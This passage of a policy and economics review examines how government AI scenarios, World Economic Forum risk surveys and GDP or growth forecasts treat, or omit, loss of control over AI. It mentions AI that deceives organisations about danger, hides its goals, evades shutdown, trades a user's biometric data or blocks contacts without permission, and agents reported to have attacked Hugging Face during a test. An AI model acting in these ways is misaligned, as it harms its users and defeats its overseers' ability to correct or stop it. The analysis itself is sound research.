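In a case study that GO-Science includes as a model for others, the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for health and care. It redefined the security axis as whether governance frameworks can manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". It also assumed that AI would be highly capable, so it kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. One of these still has misaligned AI, but the department dropped Open Frontier, in which people lose control of less capable systems. A hospital that buys ordinary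 AI agents in 2028 might learn more from Open Frontier than from Take-Off.

### Control and the UK's economic assumptions

GO-Science recognizes that control affects the economy. It expects organizations to give secure systems more autonomy, which would displace more workers, and to supervise insecure systems more closely, which would displace fewer. The Take-Off scenario is an exception, with the worst score for security and the highest for labor displacement. Organizations in this scenario adopt AI quickly despite the poor security because an arms race pushes them to and the leading system deceives them about the danger.

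However, control is missing from a separate table of economic assumptions, which covers capability, adoption, productivity, investment and demand for each scenario. Open Frontier has considerable productivity gains, with no deduction for the service outages that rogue systems cause. Take-Off has an investment boom and productivity gains without recent precedent, even though a system with hidden goals is running critical services.

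This may be reasonable for 2030. A system that hides its aims would probably keep doing good work until it had something to gain by stopping, so output would look healthy until then. The outlook to 2040 is harder to defend. In it, GO-Science writes that growth could reach unprecedented levels over the next decade and, a few paragraphs later, that misaligned AI could disrupt critical infrastructure or even threaten humanity's existence. It doesn't say how much of the growth would survive if that happened. A finance ministry that used the economic table would have figures that account for slow adoption and weak consumer demand but not for loss of control, even though the scenarios cover it.

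### Controllability as an axis of its own

A Canadian exercise treated control of AI as a separate variable. On March 26, 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to work on scenarios. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarizes the results. Cass-Beggs had previously run strategic foresight at the OECD.

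The exercise had three variables: how fast capabilities grow (five options), whether people can reliably control AI systems (yes or no), and how many developers are at the frontier (many, a few or one). That makes 5 × 2 × 3, or 30, combinations. The organizers picked five of them:

- In AI Stall, capabilities barely improve on today's, and control gets better.
- In Precarious Precipice, AI outperforms people at many tasks and is mostly controllable.
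- In Hypercompetition, two or more actors each control a superintelligence.
- In Hyperpower, a single actor controls one.
- In Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence), nobody controls it.

The last three scenarios have the same level of capability, so a reader can see what difference control makes. If people keep control, the main dangers are a catastrophic war between rivals and global tyranny by whoever is in charge, whereas losing control endangers humanity's existence. The suggested policies also change, from arms control and checks on power to preventing anyone from building an uncontrollable superintelligence. A reader can't draw any of these distinctions from the OECD's superintelligence variant, because it contains only capability scores.

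Cass-Beggs and da Mota are also unusually frank about the assumption behind scenarios in which humans keep control, such as Hypercompetition. They consider human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely, at least if one arrives soon. They include these scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for such control, and to make explicit that current efforts to build superintelligence depend on it as "a fundamental premise".

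But the selection has a gap similar to the UK's. Of the 30 combinations, 12 have uncontrollable AI that falls short of superintelligence, and the organizers chose none of them. They reasoned that less capable systems are easier to control, and that controllable systems would spread further and so create bigger problems of misuse and dependence. Both points are sensible as general tendencies, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota also note that companies and governments may adopt systems they know to be unreliable if they fear that competitors will do so first. Moderately capable AI could then be both widespread and poorly controlled.

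Precarious Precipice mentions a potential loss of control over AI agents, and some countries in it suffer local catastrophes after hastily putting unreliable AI into critical infrastructure. Open Frontier is the more useful scenario on loss of control, because people in it do lose control of AI agents.

### Small failures in everyday life

Policy Horizons Canada, a foresight organization in the Canadian government, provided facilitators for two of the discussion groups in Ottawa. Its own scenarios are much more domestic. Its *Foresight on AI* (2026) uses comics, invented letters and short stories to show what life with AI might be like.

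In the scenario Algorithms in the Shadows, institutions have rushed to deploy AI with little thought for safety, and people struggle to get mistakes fixed. In one comic, a father asks his AI assistant to order pizza and find a coupon if it can. That night he learns it traded the family's biometric data for the coupon. In another, a student complains about a friend who posts too much, and the student's phone blocks the friend without permission. Two weeks later, the friend asks why the student missed her birthday party.

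These are small cases of misalignment, in which the systems work competently toward something their users didn't want. The father can't take the data back, although the student can unblock her friend. Apollo Research would probably call both cases deviations, the mildest degree of loss of control. They are useful examples because they don't involve superhuman ability or a hidden plan, and an official with no technical background can understand them quickly.

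But the scenario has many other causes of harm, including bias, cyberattacks and models that get worse with age. Policy Horizons Canada groups them all under unreliable AI and weak accountability. A planner might therefore respond to all of them with complaint procedures and compensation, which would help the father with the coupon but do little about an agent that evades shutdown.

### How the sets compare

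| Scenario set | What varies | Treatment of control |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2026 | Speed of progress in AI capabilities | Absent |
| GO-Science, 2023 set | Capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; geopolitical context | Varied, as part of "Safety" |
| GO-Science, 2026 set | Capability; distribution and model access; security; adoption; labor displacement; global cooperation | Varied, as part of "Security" and combined with malicious use; absent from the table of economic assumptions |
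| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2025 exercise | Capability gains; controllability; number of leading developers | Varied, on its own axis; stated and held fixed within Hypercompetition and Hyperpower |
| Policy Horizons Canada, 2026 | Themes of daily life, such as companionship and unreliable AI | Varied on a small scale, in Algorithms in the Shadows |

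## How the World Economic Forum classifies AI risk

GO-Science puts control and misuse on one scale. The World Economic Forum goes further and puts nearly everything that could go wrong with AI into a single category, which it asks people to score for its annual *Global Risks Report*. The Forum also surveys employers for its *Future of Jobs Report*, which treats AI mainly as a cause of hiring and layoffs.

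### How the Forum ranks risks

The ranking comes from a survey of the Forum's own network in business, universities, governments, international organizations and civil society. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses 1,302 responses from a survey run in August and September 2025. Of the respondents, 38% came from business and 24% from academia, and more than half lived in Europe or North America. They work in many fields, so most are probably not AI specialists.

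Respondents rate a fixed list of 33 global risks, including inflation and infectious diseases. A global risk is an event or condition that could harm a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. Respondents estimate the likely impact of each risk on a scale from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum ranks the risks by average score. For the year ahead, each respondent instead picks the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis.

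The two methods can give very different results. In the 2026 edition, AI ranked 8th for the year ahead but 30th for the next two years. Only 4% of respondents, about 50 people, picked AI for the year ahead, but that was enough for 8th place because the votes were spread over so many risks. The two-year ranking uses average scores, so a small group of very worried people has little effect on it. If only a minority of respondents take loss of control seriously, the averages will mostly hide their concern.

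### One category for every harm from AI

The Forum calls its category "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" and defines it as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI" for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The definition in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) is the same. Many other risks on the list come with examples, but this one doesn't, so a respondent could reasonably include any of these:

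- Misuse: a gang defrauds pensioners with the help of AI.
- Accident: a faulty system recommends the wrong dose to hospital patients.
- Job loss: an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI.
- Loss of control: AI agents keep working toward a goal after their operators try to stop them.

A government would need different policies for each case, such as fraud policing, product testing, unemployment insurance and reliable ways to shut systems down.

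The category has had similar ranks in the last three editions:

| Edition | Risks on the list | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 34 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 33 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 33 | 30th | 5th |

In 2026, AI rose further between the two-year and ten-year rankings than any other risk. Changes from one edition to the next are much harder to interpret. AI moved from 6th to 5th in the ten-year ranking because natural resource shortages (food and water) fell from 4th to 6th. The ranks alone don't show whether respondents became more worried about AI or less worried about shortages. The respondents also change between editions, and the Forum kept only 909 responses for the 2025 edition, according to its *Global Risks Perception Survey 2024-2025* (2025).

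### Why a high rank doesn't identify the harm

Suppose half the respondents give AI a 7 because they fear losing control of it, and the other half give it a 3 because they expect modest job losses. The average is 5. AI would have the same average, and therefore the same rank, if everybody gave it a 5 because they expected serious job losses and nobody had thought about control.

Concern about loss of control plausibly explains most of the ten-year rank. The list covers other harms from AI under misinformation, cyber insecurity, armed conflict and unemployment (which explicitly includes displacement by automation), but it has no separate entry for loss of control. Respondents who scored the other harms separately might have used the AI category mainly for what was left. *Global Risks 2034* (2024), a chapter of the Forum's 2024 edition, suggests that the high rank probably reflects risks that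 could be systemic "or even existential".

But respondents don't seem to have divided the harms so neatly. In the surveys for the 2024 and 2025 editions, anyone who gave a risk the maximum score of 7 got a follow-up question about what worried them most. The concerns about AI that the Forum lists for 2024 include artificial general intelligence, misinformation, job loss, crime, bias, use in critical decisions and weapons. Several of these had their own entries. The Forum doesn't say how many people named each concern, and even a fear of general intelligence isn't necessarily a fear of losing control, since some people worry more about who will own it. The 2026 edition's description of its method doesn't mention the follow-up question.

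The low two-year rank is also ambiguous. The Forum suggests that respondents may consider harm from AI relatively distant, or may count it under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. In the second case, the rank understates how much they worry about AI in the short term.

The Forum also publishes a map of how risks cause one another, but it has the same limitation. For each of ten randomly chosen risks, respondents select up to five others that it might trigger. Someone who expects AI to escape human control can link the AI category to a risk such as disruptions to critical infrastructure, but the map won't show that loss of control was the reason.

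Splitting the category would help, and the Forum has done this before. Until the 2024 edition, AI shared a category with quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering. After the Forum separated them, AI ranked 6th over ten years and the other technologies 24th, a difference that the old category would have hidden. A further split would give respondents more work when they already have 33 risks to score twice, and nearly 200 of the people in the 2026 sample didn't score any. Asking the follow-up question and publishing the percentages would add less work.

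### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

The Forum's own analysis addresses loss of control much more clearly than its survey does. *Global risks in-depth*, the second chapter of the 2026 edition, calls it the "ultimate threat to societies". According to the chapter, this wouldn't require a sudden leap in capabilities. AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure could take over one function after another, making institutions less dependent on people, until people had little influence over the economy, culture or government. This process is known as gradual disempowerment, and the Forum cites a 2025 paper on it by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

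The chapter adds that companies using AI agents to develop better agents might stop understanding how their systems work. It also describes how an automated warning system could misread a missile test and provoke another country's AI into responding, starting a war no leader chose.

The Forum deserves credit for putting loss of control in front of executives and officials who may never read research on AI safety, and for not presenting it as a problem that only superhuman AI could cause. The discussion also improves on the previous edition by giving AI more prominence. No section title in the *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) names AI, although one is "Losing control of biotech?" That edition's chapter *Global Risks 2025* (2025) did warn against complacency about AI when it reported the low two-year rank.

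However, the 2026 passage on losing control to AI is only two paragraphs and comes at the end of a discussion about people losing their sense of purpose. The AI section opens with three points, on labor markets, on purpose and shared facts, and on military use. The key findings at the front of the edition mention that AI could affect jobs, societies and global security, but not that people could lose control of it.

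The Forum mostly recommends retraining, social protection and public education. It wants governments to monitor job turnover, trust and political volatility, but doesn't ask them to monitor failures of control. The recommendation closest to addressing control is that countries coordinate on minimum standards for safety, transparency and ethical deployment, which the Forum says would take cooperation like that on nuclear or biological weapons. Such standards could include a duty to keep systems correctable, though the Forum doesn't say so.

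The same chapter's discussion of jobs assumes that AI stays under human control. The Forum imagines AI with autonomy and reasoning that "extend beyond human-programmed constraints", but expects the gains to go to the owners of capital. The quoted phrase might only mean that AI will be able to do things nobody programmed it to do. But if AI systems had actually escaped their constraints, it is unclear why they would keep making money for their owners. The chapter varies whether AI stays under control when it discusses society, but its labor-market scenarios belong under "absent" in the classification used for other documents.

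### What the job figures measure

The Forum quotes "one estimate" of 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced by 2030, a net gain of 78 million, to show that AI might be good for employment. These are the headline figures of its own *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, for which it asked more than 1,000 employers which roles they expected to grow or shrink, and extrapolated from their answers to employment worldwide.

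The employers were asked about AI and other new technologies, the green transition, demographic change, economic uncertainty and geopolitical tensions, so the totals don't measure the effect of AI alone on jobs. A company that hires people to install solar panels adds to the 170 million, as does a care home that needs more nurses for an aging population.

A reader of the 2026 risk report could easily miss this, because the Forum gives the totals in the same sentence as the finding that 86% of companies expect AI to transform their business, and calls the totals the labor market impact. The Forum was clearer in 2024, when its passage about the combined effects of AI and climate action included an earlier estimate of 69 million jobs gained and 83 million lost.

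### What employers could say about control

An employer who expects to replace 200 clerks with AI agents presumably expects to direct those agents. Surveying more employers doesn't remove this assumption. In a large sample, one firm's excessive optimism may cancel out another's pessimism, but a mistake that nearly all firms share will remain in the average.

Such a mistake could push the job figures in either direction. If agents turned out to be hard to control, firms might keep their clerks or hire people to supervise the agents, so fewer jobs would disappear. But if many firms relied on the same few AI models, a serious failure could shut down businesses that had never planned to cut jobs.

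A survey could ask employers useful things they know about control, such as how often staff override AI agents, whether the firm has ever had to withdraw one, and whether people could still do the work by hand. The Forum could also ask how hiring plans would change if a person had to approve every important action an agent took. The answers would give a second set of job figures for a world in which firms trust AI less.

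A survey like this would still miss some of the most serious problems. Employers can't report misbehavior that a system has hidden from them, and they may not want to admit to failures they know about. Gradual disempowerment would be especially hard to detect, because each firm sees only its own decisions, all of which might look sensible.

In another survey, the Forum already asks over 11,000 executives in 116 economies to choose the five biggest threats to their country over the next two years. In the results published in 2026, harm from AI came first in three countries and was among the top five in 20. But these executives, too, choose from a list with one broad entry for AI, so their answers don't show whether any of them had loss of control in mind.

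### How the two accounts of AI fit together

The Forum's risk report cites the employers' figures on jobs alongside a much gloomier estimate, in which AI eliminates up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and unemployment rises to between 10% and 20%. As quoted, neither estimate accounts for the possibility that people lose control of AI.

The Forum's publications on jobs show less sign of its warning about control. The *Future of Jobs Report 2025* gives no alternative totals for a world in which firms can't direct their AI, but it came out a year before the 2026 warning and could hardly have used it. A more recent article, Andrea Willige's *Jobs and skills transformation*, could have. It previews the discussions of work at the Forum's 2026 annual meeting, covering skills shortages, adoption and displacement. Willige writes that the promise of AI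 "can only be realized if people have the right skills", but doesn't mention that people also need to be able to control the systems. The article is short and gives her own views, but it summarizes *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, which does mention weakening control.

The Forum puts the estimate of 78 million extra jobs and the warning about the "ultimate threat" in the same section of the risk report, but never considers how the threat would affect the estimate.

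## How GDP and productivity projections assume control

The Forum gets its job totals by asking employers what they expect. Economists who estimate AI's effect on a whole economy more often start from tasks, such as answering a customer or drafting a contract. They estimate how many of these tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, then multiply the two. None of the numbers in this simple calculation represents whether AI stays under control.

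### The task-based formula

The calculation gives a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labor and capital. A common version multiplies four numbers:

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI by the fraction of those tasks worth automating, the saving on labor, and labor's share of the cost.

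A task is exposed if AI could do most of it, and worth automating if the AI would cost less than the people who do it. Each task counts in proportion to its value, so the first two numbers together give the share of GDP that AI affects. The last two numbers together give the saving on an affected task.

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, published in 1978. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and AI cuts its cost by 10%. The people and equipment this frees can produce something else, so the economy gains about 0.2%. The theorem works best for small changes, and economists who model a fully automated economy use other methods. The calculation also assumes that the cheaper books are as good as the old ones. If the AI hid a few losses in them, the true gain would be smaller than 0.2%, and nobody would know until later.

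### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; circulated as a draft in 2024) gives the best-known estimate of this kind. It takes 19.9% of tasks as exposed to AI and 23% of those as worth automating, so AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy. It assumes a labor saving of 27%, the average of a 14% gain in a customer service study and a 40% gain in a writing experiment. Because labor is a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, their total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

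Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high. The early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn because success is easy to recognize. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. He expected AI to save less on these tasks, so he cut the estimate to under 0.53%. People would also find AI's work hardest to check on these tasks, but the estimate includes no separate cost for that.

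He also allowed for new tasks that add to GDP while harming society, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. This is more than most forecasters do, but it doesn't account for losing control of AI, because a manipulative algorithm that makes money is doing what its owner wants.

### Projections from banks and budget offices

Other forecasters get very different numbers. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7%, and US labor productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years after widespread adoption. Output per hour would then be about 16% higher than it would otherwise be. Labor productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's, but that difference explains only a small part of the gap. A 2025 OECD estimate falls between the two, at 0.4 to 1.3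 percentage points a year.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses Acemoglu's formula with an extra factor for how many firms have adopted AI so far. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimates that 40% of the economy is exposed, twice Acemoglu's share. Most of the difference comes from applying different thresholds to the same data. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could do at least 90% of it, while Arnon sets the threshold at 50%. Arnon also expects labor savings to grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. His projected boost to productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points a year in the early 2030s and then fades.

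The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares economic projections for the US Congress. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. AI accounts for little of this growth. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI. According to Columbia Gorge News, former CBO director Elmendorf said he would assume a bigger boost, but also said, "I don't think anybody can know".

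| Projection | Gain from AI | Horizon | AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Global GDP up 7%; US labor productivity growth up almost 1.5 points a year | Ten years after widespread adoption | No deduction in the headline figures |
| Acemoglu | TFP up by at most 0.66% | Ten years | Allows for harmful uses, but the formula has no term for AI that people can't direct |
| OECD, 2025 | Labor productivity growth up 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Ten years | No deduction in the headline range |
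| Arnon | TFP and GDP up 1.5%, nearly 3% and 3.7% | 2035, 2055 and 2075 | Warns that the estimates ignore possible falls in product quality |
| CBO, as reported by Fortune | GDP up 1% | 2036 | CBO's summary mentions AI only as a boost to productivity |

Of these forecasts, Arnon's comes closest to allowing for AI failures, but its warning about product quality concerns reliability more than control. The forecasts differ by a factor of about 20 because the forecasters disagree about how much AI can do, how fast firms will adopt it and how much it will save.

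Economists do consider what could reduce the gains from AI. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a once-in-a-generation productivity shock from AI could cut US deficits by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036, but it also describes five forces that could offset more than half of that reduction. The forces listed in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026) include longer lifespans, a shrinking labor force and a possible AI arms race. Each of these could strain the budget even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

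### Where control would enter the formula

Control would affect the formula in at least three ways, through the cost of checking AI's work, the speed of adoption and the chance of a large loss.

Checking reduces the saving on each task. If a lawyer needs 40 minutes to review a contract that would take an hour to write, AI has saved at most a third of the lawyer's time. Checking can also make a task not worth automating, so it lowers two of the four numbers. Arnon's exposure data already contain an assumption about checking. By his reading, AI could do 90% to 99% of the work in more than a quarter of US employment "with minimal oversight". Minimal oversight might not be enough for AI that sometimes conceals mistakes.

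*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid AI adoption, does include these costs. It treats verification, quality assurance and liability as a wedge between what AI can do and what firms hand over to it, which limits adoption. That is reasonable for firms that wait until AI is safe enough, but some firms will adopt AI early and pay for the checking, and for them the cost should be subtracted from the saving per task.

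Incidents could slow adoption too. Arnon bases his adoption path partly on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, which 40% to 50% of workers were using by the end of the first decade. Firms didn't delay buying computers for fear that the machines would pursue their own goals. Adoption multiplies the other factors in his estimate, so if a series of incidents held adoption in 2035 to two-thirds of what he expects, his projected gain would fall from 1.5% to 1%.

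None of the existing factors can account for a rare large loss, because they describe typical use and limit AI's effect on the economy to the tasks it performs. An AI agent that schedules maintenance for a power company might save it a few thousand dollars a week, but if it caused a blackout, the cost could be thousands of times greater and fall mostly on other people.

### A hypothetical calculation

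The following example uses Acemoglu's figures for the tasks affected and the saving, and invented figures for everything else. Suppose that checking AI's work costs 4% of what the affected tasks used to cost, and that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a failure that costs the economy three times the annual value of those tasks in lost output. The expected annual loss is 1% of 300%, or 3%, of that value.

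| | Saving on each affected task | Gain for the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| After checking | 10.4% | 0.48% |
| After checking and the expected loss | 7.4% | 0.34% |

The two deductions remove about half of the gain. But in 99 years out of 100 there would be no disaster, and people would see a gain of 0.48%. In the remaining year, output would fall by nearly 14%.

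The chance of at least one such failure in ten years is just under 10%. A forecaster could accept every number in the example and still publish a projection that omits the loss, because the loss probably won't happen. CBO said in January 2026 that it develops its projections to fall "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes". This is a sensible rule for a budget office, and it means that CBO's figure for AI isn't evidence that its staff consider a loss of control impossible.

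The example assumes the loss lasts one year. If people could not regain control, the loss would continue every year afterward, and the deduction would be larger for longer forecasts.

### What past data already include

Economists' data already include some of the time people spend checking AI output. As RAND explains, economists measure TFP as a residual, the growth in output per hour that remains after subtracting the parts that come from better-qualified workers and more capital. If staff work extra hours to correct an AI's false citations, hours rise without any extra output, and TFP is lower. The experiments behind the savings figures also include some checking, because most of them measured people who were using an AI tool, and any time spent reading its output reduced the measured saving. The 4% for checking in the example should therefore include only checks beyond the ones people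 made in the experiments, so that the same time isn't counted twice.

The data can't include a loss of control that hasn't happened yet, so a forecast based only on past data would put its cost at zero, however accurate the data were. The record of AI's economic effects is also thin so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on aggregate productivity appears small. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

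The experiments also missed problems that take time to appear. Arnon uses results that include a 56% increase in programming speed and an 18% increase in how many new hires stay in their jobs. Programming speed can be measured the same day, but a security flaw in the code might not cause trouble for years.

### Checking as a limit on growth

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present a model whose central variable is the cost of checking what AI agents have done. They argue that as agents get cheaper, the main limit on growth will be people's capacity to do this checking.

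In the model, firms have a reason to automate a task when an AI agent costs less than a worker. Whether anyone can afford to check the result is a separate matter, and depends on this cost:

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience.

Finding out whether a decision was right can take milliseconds, as when a programmer compiles code, or years, as when an investor backs a new company. More experienced people can judge sooner, which lowers the cost of checking unless they become so scarce that their higher wages outweigh the time saved. If checking costs more than the firm is willing to pay for safety, the task falls in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms still use AI for such tasks because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the risk.

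This zone grows over time because cheaper computing lowers the cost of automation but does not give people more hours for checking. Automation may also reduce the number of people who can check, because junior staff no longer learn by doing routine work. Firms could use AI to check AI at very little cost, but the two systems may miss the same errors.

The losses come from work that is both misaligned and unchecked:

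loss = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share of AI work verified) × amount of AI labor.

In this model, if alignment is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and people verify 60% of the work, the loss is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4% of all AI labor. The loss is zero only if alignment is perfect or people verify everything, so a projection without a loss term would need one of these to be true.

The losses drain the economy's capital, but they may not show up at first. An AI hedge fund might earn steady returns for years by taking a hidden risk that eventually ruins it. Catalini and colleagues cite the property business Zillow Offers as a real precedent. In 2021, its pricing algorithm overvalued homes and left the company with large hidden risks. No AI turned against anyone, but the figures looked fine until the losses appeared.

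The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much GDP would change. It also undervalues unchecked work, which adds nothing to output in the equations even if the AI got it right. An unchecked invoice with the correct total is still useful. Catalini and colleagues also describe measured GDP booming while unverified work does hidden damage. That could happen, but it doesn't follow from their production equation, which counts only verified AI work. The model is more useful for explaining why checking could become expensive than for deciding how much to subtract from a forecast.

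### When modest capability makes the omission harmless

Acemoglu could answer most of these objections well. In his estimate, AI does 4.6% of the economy's work and people do the rest. If something went wrong, firms could give AI's share back to people. They would lose a gain of 0.66% and pay for the damage. In the hypothetical example, the 1-in-100 failure would have to cost nearly half a year's GDP to cancel the gain that remains after checking. Tools that draft emails and suggest replies to customers are very unlikely to cause that much damage. For AI of this kind, leaving out control probably makes the estimate somewhat too high, but doesn't change the conclusion that the gain is small.

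The defense fails once AI agents can carry out long tasks without supervision and have access to systems that other people depend on. The possible damage then no longer depends on the value of the task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to be taking a test, which adds almost nothing to GDP, and they harmed a different company. Checking also gets harder, because a person may need days to reconstruct what an agent did over a weekend. AI can reach this level without matching people at everything, and the July attack suggests that some agents already have.

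Forecasters who assume much more capable AI can't use Acemoglu's defense, even if they use his formula. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much more productive consultants, data analysts and managers become as AI models improve, and extrapolated the trend. It puts the average productivity boost for the decade at 175%, and multiplies this by 19.9% of tasks and a labor share of 57% to get a total gain of about 20%. This is much too large, because the formula needs the time saved, and a worker who becomes 175% more productive saves only about 64% of the time on the same work. The calculation also omits the adjustment for which tasks are worth automating, which would cut the 20% to under 5%. But the bigger problem for control is that AI this useful would be doing most of the work itself, so the people beside it would have far more output to check and less time to check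 each piece.

A ten-year horizon helps only if AI's capabilities stay modest for those ten years. In Arnon's projections, which run to 2075, AI still affects only about 15% of the economy after two decades, and labor savings level off around 40%. If he is right, control may never matter much to his figures. But if AI becomes far more capable, his estimate of the gain will probably be too low, and the lack of any allowance for failures will matter much more. He warns that future developments in AI could change the estimates significantly, but his list of what they leave out doesn't include AI that people can no longer direct.

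## How growth models turn AI into owned capital

Acemoglu and Arnon estimate the gains if AI does a modest share of the economy's work. Other economists use growth models, which are sets of equations for how output changes over years or decades, to ask what would happen if AI could do nearly all the work. In most of these models, AI is a kind of machine that people own. It does what its owners want, and they collect the income.

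### What changes when machines can do human work

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can make from its inputs. Economists usually start with two inputs: capital, such as machines and buildings, and labor, the work people do. One simple version is

output = ∛(capital × labor × labor).

If this economy gets eight times as many machines but no more workers, output only doubles, because there are too few people to run the machines. Each worker now produces twice as much, so wages also double, and workers still receive two-thirds of national income.

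Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey what economists expect if machines no longer need workers. In the simplest case, the formula becomes

output = *A* × capital + *B* × labor.

Here *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and *B* is what one worker produces. Output is now the sum of the inputs instead of their product. Machines can build more machines without people, so capital grows quickly, and workers' share of output shrinks toward zero even if nobody's pay falls.

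### Why income flows to the owners of computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the consequences for an economy that runs on computing power. The starting point is AI that can do every economically valuable kind of work, given enough chips and energy. For each kind of work,

work done = human labor + computing power ÷ computing power needed per unit of work.

Suppose an economy has ten workers, and AI needs 100 units of computing power to do what one of them does in a year. The rest of the argument takes four steps:

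1. Owners can move computing power to wherever it adds most to output. In the long run, an extra unit therefore adds the same amount in every use, say $500 a year.
2. A person who works for a year frees 100 units of computing power for something else. That is worth 100 × $500, or $50,000.
3. No employer will pay more than $50,000, because computing power would be cheaper. If one employer pays less, a rival can profit by offering more. The wage therefore settles at $50,000.
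4. The ten workers together save 1,000 units, however much computing power the economy has. Output is therefore $500 × (computing power + 1,000).

As the economy builds more data centers, wages stay the same and all the extra income goes to the owners of computing power:

| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Owners' income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | 50% |
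| 9,000 units | $5 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million | 10% |
| 99,000 units | $50 million | $0.5 million | $49.5 million | 1% |

The actual gap between human and computer capacity could be far larger. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains together would perform only about 10²⁸.

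The model leaves people some jobs. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which output can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without holding growth back. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality may be supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but only because the computing power needed to replace the workers would cost more than their wages.

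The examples of bottleneck work include decision making, national security and policing. By Restrepo's definition, AI can do these jobs without human guidance. Autonomous systems would then do much of the work of protecting property, including their owners' claims to the systems, but the model still assumes that the owners get paid.

Restrepo doesn't discuss alignment or whether AI stays controllable. He mentions existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) only as a problem that society could use its computing power to reduce.

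### When AI also does the research

AI could also speed up growth by inventing things. Better technology raises output, which pays for more chips. AI running on those chips can do more research and improve technology again. Whether this feedback builds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that research effort has to grow by about 3% for technology to improve by 1%. If AI did the research but people still did everything else, a 1% improvement would allow about 1% more research. That would improve technology by another third of a percent, then a ninth, and so on, with each gain smaller than the last. But computer chips have improved much more readily, by about 5% for each 1% increase in research effort. If AI research depended only on better chips, each round of improvement would be larger than the one before.

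Research could expand quickly at first even if the feedback eventually faded. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if the software were as efficient as the human brain. If AI did production as well as research, growth would probably keep accelerating until natural resources became scarce.

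Restrepo expects faster growth when AI does science, but no explosion, mainly because he fixes the growth rate of computing power in advance. In the feedback loop that Trammell and Korinek describe, a richer economy can instead build chips faster.

Trammell and Korinek discuss dangerous AI in their conclusion, where they describe a complete end to economic activity as "perhaps the most extreme form of economic transformation" and recommend research on alignment. They also point out that AI running automated factories could affect the physical world without human help. But this is a case of "mentioned without changing any outcome", because their summary table of long-run scenarios has columns only for growth, the labor share and wages, and no row in which people lose control.

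### Scenarios for full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, put numbers on the path to full automation. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and let AI take over harder tasks as computing power grows. Their four scenarios are:

- **Business as usual.** AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain. Output grows about 2% a year, and wages rise with it.
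- **Baseline AGI.** AI can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete.
- **Aggressive AGI.** AI can do every task within five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- **Bout of automation.** AI takes over many tasks quickly, but some stay out of reach. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

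Korinek's summary of this work, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), stresses the complexity of human tasks and the speed of AI progress as causes of the differences. As in the OECD's four scenarios, control of AI doesn't vary.

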